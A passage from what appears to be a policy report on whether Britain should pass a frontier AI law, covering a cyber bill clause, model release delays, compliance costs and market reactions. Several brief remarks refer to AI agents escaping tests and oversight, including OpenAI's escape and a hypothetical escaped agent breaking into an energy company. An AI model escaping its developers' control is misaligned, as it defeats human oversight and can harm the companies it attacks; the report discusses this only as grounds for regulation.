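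The bill's ordinary reporting duties would not fill the gap that OpenAI's escape exposed. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that a regulated organisation would have to give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. If an escaped agent broke into a British energy company, the company would have to report the attack. The agent's developer might know far more about the cause but would not have to report it unless the new clause or later regulations covered the developer.

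Much of this depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act and that Parliament scrutinises less closely than the Act itself. Telecompaper reports that the government will consult industry on these rules. The choice of tests, the trigger for an inspection and the treatment of foreign developers could all change a company's costs considerably. The clause is therefore a reason for developers to expect British rules, but they don't yet know what most of those rules will be.

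The bill was close to passing in early December. The Commons considered changes made by the Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December. But the government does not expect to enforce the bill until 2028, according to a report by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cited in KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

Smith objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament hardly any time to examine it. The complaint is fair, because the government went from considering new AI powers to tabling them in a week, after spending years gathering views on a frontier law that it has not introduced. The promised consultation will help with the details, but Parliament will probably have granted the power by then.

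### Would a British law cost access to frontier models?

Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds's warning about access on 6 December concerned a different kind of law, a general frontier law, and in particular compulsory independent testing before release. He saw the race as mainly between the United States and China, and thought that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he still prefers oversight by sector, which is essentially the method of the 2023 white paper.

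The reply from Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, is legally right, because Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it already does for foreign medicines and cars. There is also a company to regulate in Britain, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Reynolds can accept all of this because his argument is about how developers would respond, and Parliament can't make them sell in Britain.

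A law too light to drive a developer out of Britain could still lead it to launch its models there late. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, 4% of it in Britain. Leaving would cost it $2 billion a year, so only a very burdensome law would make that worthwhile. Suppose also that a new model would raise its British sales by 15%, or $300 million a year. Launching the model a month late in Britain would cost only $25 million. If the developer had to spend an extra $40 million to finish a compulsory test in time for the global launch, it would do better to launch there a month late.

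A law that costs a developer too little to drive it away could still delay its models. Calling a month's delay "lost access" is an exaggeration, but the delay matters when the newest models are also the best at finding software flaws. British companies would have to defend themselves with an older model against attackers who might already have the new one. Delay also has other causes. Britain has no frontier law, yet developers already delay or withhold 7% of releases there, according to a count that Smith cites.

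The EU is the obvious test of Reynolds's prediction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell there despite the threat of large fines, and all three signed the whole Code. This is good evidence that a frontier law need not drive away the leading developers. It is weaker evidence for Britain, because a developer might accept a costly duty to reach the EU's market of about 450 million people but not to reach Britain's of about 70 million.

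The comparison also depends on what the British law would require. If Britain accepted the safety framework and incident reports that a developer already prepares for Brussels, the law would add almost no cost and market size would hardly matter. Market size would matter much more if Britain ran a separate test, with its own examiners and a power to block the release. Reynolds's argument is therefore quite strong against compulsory testing before release, but weak against most of the rest of the committee's list. Protecting whistleblowers in London, for example, gives no developer a sensible reason to withhold a model.

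One British case supports him. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new British users, after the government secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple kept selling phones in Britain and withdrew only the feature it could not offer on the government's terms. A frontier developer might treat a single model in roughly the same way. But the order defeated the purpose of the feature, and a duty to report accidents would not do that to a chatbot.

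The American government then took Apple's side, and by August 2025 it was saying that Britain had backed down. Washington may be a bigger threat to British access than the developers. An administration that resents foreign rules could restrict exports even if the companies wanted to sell, and it might not be deterred by the $2 billion they would lose. Narayan's account of working with the American government to keep AISI's access suggests that British ministers take this risk seriously.

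Staying without a law gives Britain limited protection against American restrictions. The export directive of June 2026 shut out British citizens too, although Britain had passed no frontier law to provoke it. Restraint may earn some goodwill, but nobody outside the two governments can say how much. Britain has no public guarantee of access in return for forgoing a law. If it wants more secure access, it could ask for a written agreement in exchange for keeping its rules close to American ones.

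Officials also fear for AISI's early access to models, because a developer may speak less freely to government scientists if a regulator can use what they learn to fine the company. Europe's experience is again somewhat reassuring, since Anthropic has offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency even though the Commission has the power to fine Anthropic. Britain could also separate testing from enforcement. AISI would go on testing by agreement, a different body would enforce the law, and AISI could share its findings with that body only when they revealed a serious and immediate danger. AISI would still have no right of access, so this arrangement would fill fewer of the gaps the committee identified, but it would also carry less risk.

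Byrne's reply also has a limit, because terms of sale would not necessarily apply to a model that a developer in San Francisco uses only for its own research. Yet Byrne told Burnham that the urgent debate was now about companies using AI to improve AI with no humans in the loop. The EU is already finding it hard to apply a product law to that kind of use. Reynolds has a point that one medium-sized country can't do much about this danger alone. California, which has fewer people than Britain, has managed to pass a law that requires developers to report on it, but it has the advantage that many of them are based there.

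### Flexibility or prolonged uncertainty

Waiting preserved some flexibility. A British law written in 2023 would probably have used a compute threshold, and ministers would now be arguing about whether to raise it. Britain has instead been able to watch the EU postpone part of its Act and see which incidents California's definitions missed. It can also read the safety frameworks that California's law requires developers to publish, without passing a law of its own. A country with few frontier developers also gives up less by legislating after others.

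Flexibility is only useful if the government acts on what it learns. The conditions a Conservative government set in February 2024 provide a way to check whether it does. They don't bind Labour, but they are still the clearest test a British government has published.

| Condition for binding duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing safeguards are inadequate, and a targeted remedy exists | Largely met: agents escaped from tests this year, and other governments' laws offer remedies to copy |
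| Voluntary commitments may not be enough | Largely met: Narayan says Britain can't rely solely on the companies, and AISI's access still needs negotiating |
| Existing powers can't deal with the risk | Met for access and for halting a release, though the cyber bill may change this |
| A law would not unduly dampen innovation or competition | Disputed, mainly because of Reynolds's argument about access |

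Only the last condition is still seriously in doubt, and whether it holds depends on the duty. Another general consultation would not settle it. Ministers could instead ask developers which of the duties they already meet under EU and Californian law would make them delay a British launch if Britain imposed them too, and publish the answers.

Companies have received conflicting signals about whether a law is coming. They could reasonably conclude from what Reynolds said that none is, but from other statements that one is. In the week or so before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6 called for testing before release to become the norm. Burnham told MPs that the day's discussion marked "the start of a new conversation about AI", more than three and a half years after the white paper. He wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's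 Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Burnham intends to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Byrne's committee is gathering evidence on a global convention. International rules would answer much of Reynolds's objection, because a developer could not avoid them by skipping Britain. But they would take years to negotiate, and Parliament would probably have to pass a law to carry them out. Britain would also be asking other governments to accept binding duties that it had so far declined to impose at home.

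Since about 2025, waiting has prolonged uncertainty more than it has preserved useful choices. Ministers could keep most of their flexibility and still give companies a much clearer idea of what to expect. They could legislate now to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, accept documents prepared for the EU, and rule out compulsory pre-release approval for the rest of this Parliament. If they would rather have no frontier law, they could commit to that for a fixed period and explain what would change their minds. Companies could plan around either course more easily than around a law that keeps being postponed.

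## What is known about the effect on growth

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the most direct evidence so far on Reynolds's argument about access, and the source of the figure that developers delay or withhold 7% of releases in Britain. GovAI, a research group, collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States and, if not, used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

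### Delayed and withheld models

The developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). GovAI counts 68 cases, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays.

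The gap between the EU and Britain is about 15 releases, although their data protection laws are much alike. GovAI thinks the likely reason is that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, the wording of a law may matter less to a launch than how regulators apply it. But the study can't separate the effect of strict enforcement from that of slow guidance. The EU also had the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* lists it among the reasons companies most often give for late launches.

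The figure of 56 could be too high, because public evidence about a delay comes largely from the company responsible, which may prefer to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, and it has campaigned loudly against European rules. Its explanations may still be true, but the results of a study of four companies depend heavily on how each one behaves.

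Access to the very best model has been better than the percentages suggest. Britain never had to wait for the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build on that model from the first day. If every delayed or withheld release in the EU had arrived 71 days late, the average delay across all 375 releases would have been about eight days. Never getting a model is worse than getting it 71 days late, though customers can often use a rival's model and lose only the difference in quality.

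The data end two months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The duties applied during the last ten months of the study, but companies that ignored them faced no fine, and some apparently did ignore them. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). If that is right, about a third of the models that needed a summary were available without one. A law will cause few delays while companies can launch without obeying it, so the lack of delays attributed to the AI Act up to May is weak evidence about its effect now. GovAI's researchers themselves warned that enforcement could create new barriers, according to Figueiredo's *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release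 of frontier AI in Europe* (2026).

One launch since then shows how hard it is to find the cause of a delay. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, reached the United States on 8 September 2026, Britain 76 days later and the EU 90 days later, on 7 December. Britain has no frontier AI law, so unless Meta held back the British launch to prepare for the European one, the AI Act can explain at most the last two weeks of the EU's wait. Muse also works inside WhatsApp, which raises privacy and competition questions unrelated to frontier safety.

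Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had become better at compliance and keener to sell everywhere, and that regulators had made the data protection rules clearer. The European Parliament is now considering further changes to those rules. Based on GovAI's evidence, clarifying the data rules would probably have improved European access up to May more than relaxing the AI Act would have.

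Some of the most capable models fall outside this count because developers gave them only to selected organisations. The EU got access to one of these months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation, following the American export controls of June.

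### What compliance costs a developer

Besides causing delay, a frontier law makes companies spend money on compliance. The best available estimate of the cost of complying with EU duties for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023). The non-profit estimated that the strictest version then under discussion would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

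*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a training programme for one of this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For a model that cost $500 million, The Future Society's range comes to

0.0007 × $500 million = $350,000

0.0134 × $500 million = $6.7 million

The upper figure would pay for a reasonably large safety and legal team. It is also less than three days of sales for a model that brings in $1 billion a year, so even a short delay could cost the developer of such a model more than all the paperwork.

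The Future Society used the memo to argue for stricter rules, which is a reason for some caution, although it says its assumptions were very conservative. More importantly, the memo predates the Code of Practice, so it could not include the cost of the Code's specific commitments on outside evaluators, incident reports and the protection of model weights. Security against a determined foreign government could cost far more than documentation. But a developer would buy much of that security anyway to protect a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and only spending beyond that is a cost of the law.

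Much larger percentages appear in arguments about the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports estimates of compliance costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 paper by Laurer and colleagues. That paper covered high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The 17% figure assumes a system that cost €170,000 to develop and a company that was not already doing any of the required work, which gives a compliance cost of about €29,000 a year.

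The 17% figure is relevant to a small company selling recruitment software, and even there it is close to a worst case. Applying it to a $500 million frontier model would give a bill of $85 million, an estimate nobody has made. The percentage falls as models get more expensive, because much of the work of writing a document or setting up a reporting system costs about the same for any model.

SB 53 and RAISE appear to have no comparable estimate. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". As an alternative, it asks ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow some Californian privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. This is a quick way to find tasks that an official estimate has left out, but a poor way to measure costs, because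 three chatbots trained on much the same text can easily make the same mistake.

As a rough illustration, suppose that complying with SB 53 required a developer to hire ten extra people at $400,000 each and spend another $1 million on lawyers, for a total of $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. The extra cost is probably lower for the leading developers, which already did much of what the law requires.

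Complying with a second law also costs a developer less than complying with the first. *Frontier AI Regulations*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists mostly the same dangers under SB 53 and the EU Code, so a developer can use most of its tests for both. Adding up the full cost of each law would therefore count the same work more than once.

### Lessons from privacy law and size thresholds

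Nobody has yet measured what a frontier AI law does to investment or innovation, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of regulation. The GDPR is the most studied case. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. If deals in both places had been moving in step, a change in the gap between them would show the law's effect. In a 2018 working paper, they estimated that, relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

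These effects are large, but part of their size comes from comparing Europe with America. Suppose each side had 100 deals, and the law led investors to move ten of them from Europe to America. Europe would then have 18% fewer deals than America (90 against 110), although it had lost only 10% of its own. The study also covers only the first few months, so it can't distinguish cancelled investments from postponed ones. Like the firm in the earlier investment example, some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce a new and rather vague law.

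*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

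The missing new apps account for much of that loss. Nobody can predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many developers try, some of the apps that never appear would have been very popular. The study has no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, because the store serves Europe and the rest of the world together. Some of the fall could therefore have other causes, such as changes in Google's policies. The estimate also leaves out whatever people gained from better privacy.

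Frontier AI works differently because a developer doesn't release a thousand cheap models and wait to see which one becomes popular, and an extra $5 million seldom decides whether a $500 million project goes ahead. The closest equivalent to the app store is the large number of people who modify open-weight models. A law that led developers to stop publishing weights could prevent many small experiments, including some that nobody would have thought to ask for. The EU has limited this risk for people who modify models by exempting changes that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. The effect on the original developers' willingness to publish is harder to judge.

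Both GDPR studies concern a law that applies to almost any business with European customers, however small. A frontier law with a high threshold exempts most companies, but a company just below the threshold may avoid growing. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied this problem among French companies in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). Many French labour rules, including a duty to set up certain worker committees, apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. They found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below that threshold. When demand grew, firms of that size also increased their innovation less than other firms did.

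"The Impact of Regulation on Innovation" estimates that French labor rules for firms with 50 or more employees acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profit and reduced total innovation in France by about 5.4%. The loss was almost entirely in small improvements. Firms just below 50 employees had little reason to make a small improvement that would push them slightly over the threshold, but a breakthrough could still be worth the extra regulation.

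The French result is large because France has a great many small and medium-sized companies that could reach 50 employees. Few AI developers are near $500 million in revenue. Take the invented cost of $5 million a year, and suppose a developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It needs

$5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million

in extra sales to cover the cost of passing the threshold. Only a company that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $525 million gains by holding back. If its sales were doubling every year, it would pass through that range in less than a month. A threshold of this kind should do little damage to a fast-growing developer, though it could matter more to a slow-growing one that had just started training large models.

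The EU's compute threshold could have a stronger effect, because a developer can plan to stop training just below 10^25 FLOP, and above that line the EU has no exemption for developers with low revenue. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just below the threshold, as they did with French firms. But outsiders' estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two, which would make a cluster harder to detect. The Commission could run the test reliably if it collected exact compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold.

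### Whether developers have left California

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 might drive engineers out of California. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence against the more dramatic predictions, because SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047 and companies rarely move in their first year under a new rule.

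When Newsom signed SB 53, the governor's office said that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and cited figures showing that the state had 15.7% of American job advertisements for AI work in 2024, compared with 8.8% in Texas. Researchers can use these figures as a baseline, but a later fall would not by itself show that the law was responsible. California also has expensive housing and high taxes, and companies move for other reasons too. In July 2024, for example, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX, now a signatory of the White House Accord, would leave the state for Texas, and gave a law about schools and gender identity as the last straw.

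Moving to a state without a frontier law would also do little to avoid SB 53. The law's definitions depend on what a developer has trained and how much it earns, not where its head office is, so a company that moved to Austin and kept selling in California would presumably still have to comply. A better test of the law's effect would compare hiring for AI research with hiring for other software work, inside and outside California, before and after January 2026. The cost of SB 53 is probably so small that it would be hard to detect even with this comparison.

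### Start-ups, business customers and trust

Most AI start-ups build products on somebody else's model, so a frontier law affects them through the model's price, quality and release date. The price effect is likely to be tiny. If a developer with $10 billion in sales spent $10 million a year on compliance and passed all of it on to customers, prices would rise by 0.1%, or $50 a year for a start-up that pays $50,000 for access. A delayed release could hurt the start-up much more, particularly if a competitor in another country already had the new model.

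The few start-ups that train their own frontier models are exempt from most of SB 53's duties until their revenue passes $500 million, but the EU's heavier duties can begin before they have sold anything. The same $5 million that would be a minor expense for OpenAI could pay for a good part of a young company's research team. Investors may also hesitate to fund a company whose duties depend on how the Commission interprets "adequate".

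A law that applies to everyone tends to favour companies that can spread its cost over more sales. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors shortly after the GDPR took effect. They also found that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated, because websites tended to keep the big suppliers. A frontier law limited to the largest developers should have less of this effect, and might slightly help their smaller rivals. It would lose that advantage if its threshold stayed fixed while ordinary companies grew past it.

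Supporters of regulation hope it will lead hospitals, banks and other business customers to trust AI more and therefore adopt more of it. The evidence for this is thin. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that about 70% thought AI regulation was necessary and only 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66% said they used AI regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it much, so low trust doesn't always prevent adoption.

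A wrong diagnosis from a hospital's AI tool can do more harm than a bad recipe from a chatbot, however, so trust may matter more for the uses that businesses have been slow to adopt. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks companies that have considered AI why they don't use it. They most often cite a lack of expertise, but some cite uncertainty about legal consequences, such as who is liable for damage. This gives some support to the idea that settling liability would encourage adoption.

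National differences also suggest that AI law explains only a small part of adoption. In 2024, according to Eurostat, 27.6% of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 3.1% in Romania. Both countries had the same AI Act, so skills, company size and the mix of industries must explain most of this ninefold difference. The EU average rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, while the duties for general-purpose models were coming into force. But the models were also getting much better, so these figures can't show whether the law helped or hindered adoption.

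To test the trust argument, researchers would need to see whether hospitals or banks became more willing to buy AI products after a particular rule took effect, compared with similar organisations that the rule didn't cover. Illinois's audits might eventually make this possible if customers could see which developers had passed. More simply, researchers could offer buyers the same AI product with and without an independent audit and compare what they would pay.

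### The sell-off after the midterm elections

Investors appeared to judge regulation much faster in November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, its biggest one-day drop since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The hundred largest companies on the exchange lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith read the sell-off as a response to the new balance of power in Congress.

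The election probably did contribute, but the pattern of losses points to data centres more than to frontier AI laws.

| Company | Main link to AI | Change in share price, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Develops frontier models; runs data centres | –2.2% |
| Amazon | Develops models; runs data centres | –2.2% |
| Microsoft | Develops models; runs data centres | –3.6% |
| GE Vernova | Makes power equipment | –7.4% |
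| Nvidia | Makes AI chips | –9% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing power | –10% |
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing power | –15% |
| AMD | Makes AI chips | –17% |

Alphabet fell less than the index, although it owns Google DeepMind and should have been among the hardest hit if investors had mainly feared safety frameworks and audits. The companies with the biggest losses sell chips or rent out computing power, and a frontier law would affect most of them only if it led developers to buy less computing power. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* also linked the fall to fears of slower data centre construction. Democrats had won many governorships, and local opposition to data centres was growing. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028.

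The size of the fall is also hard to reconcile with the cost of complying with a frontier law. Suppose twelve developers each had to spend $10 million a year on compliance for ever. At a 10% discount rate, that is worth

12 × $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $1.2 billion

today, about one two-thousandth of $2.5 trillion. Investors could have feared something much more severe, such as a government power to block training. But then they were pricing a law that nobody had introduced, and their guess tells us nothing about the effect of SB 53 or the EU Code.

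Other pressures were already pushing prices down. The Nasdaq had lost nearly 12% since its record on 6 October, so it was about 7% below the record before trading began on 5 November. Interest rates had risen since late summer, making it harder for companies like CoreWeave to borrow, and investors doubted that the enormous spending on data centres would pay off. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen by half or more in a month.

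Whether the market as a whole appears to have welcomed the election depends on which day is measured. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports that shares rose on the first day after the vote, because investors were relieved to have a clear result, and then fell on the second.

The recovery began the next morning. In BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street stocks in relief rally after heavy AI-related selloff* (2026), the fund manager Gerry Sparrow said that most of the feared disruption to AI construction would probably not happen, and blamed the selloff on "the uncertainty of the change in government". His explanation fits the economics of waiting quite well, but it is only one investor's view. The broader S&P 500 index had nearly made up its losses by 11 November (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*), and AI shares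 were still recovering on 1 December (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*). The Democrats' victory still stood, so investors may have decided that they had overreacted to it, or other good news may have outweighed the same fears.

Economists can sometimes isolate a law's effect by comparing the share prices of affected and unaffected companies on a day when a surprising decision about the law arrives and little else happens. The days after a national election are about the worst choice, because investors are also changing their expectations about taxes, energy, trade and construction. The day of a surprise veto or court ruling on a particular frontier AI law would work better.

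A cleaner result would still measure expected profits rather than growth. Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public on 5 November, so other companies' share prices reflected its prospects only indirectly. Share prices also leave out most of the effect on customers. If a law made developers pay for faults that hospitals now pay for, it could lower developers' share prices and lead more hospitals to use AI.
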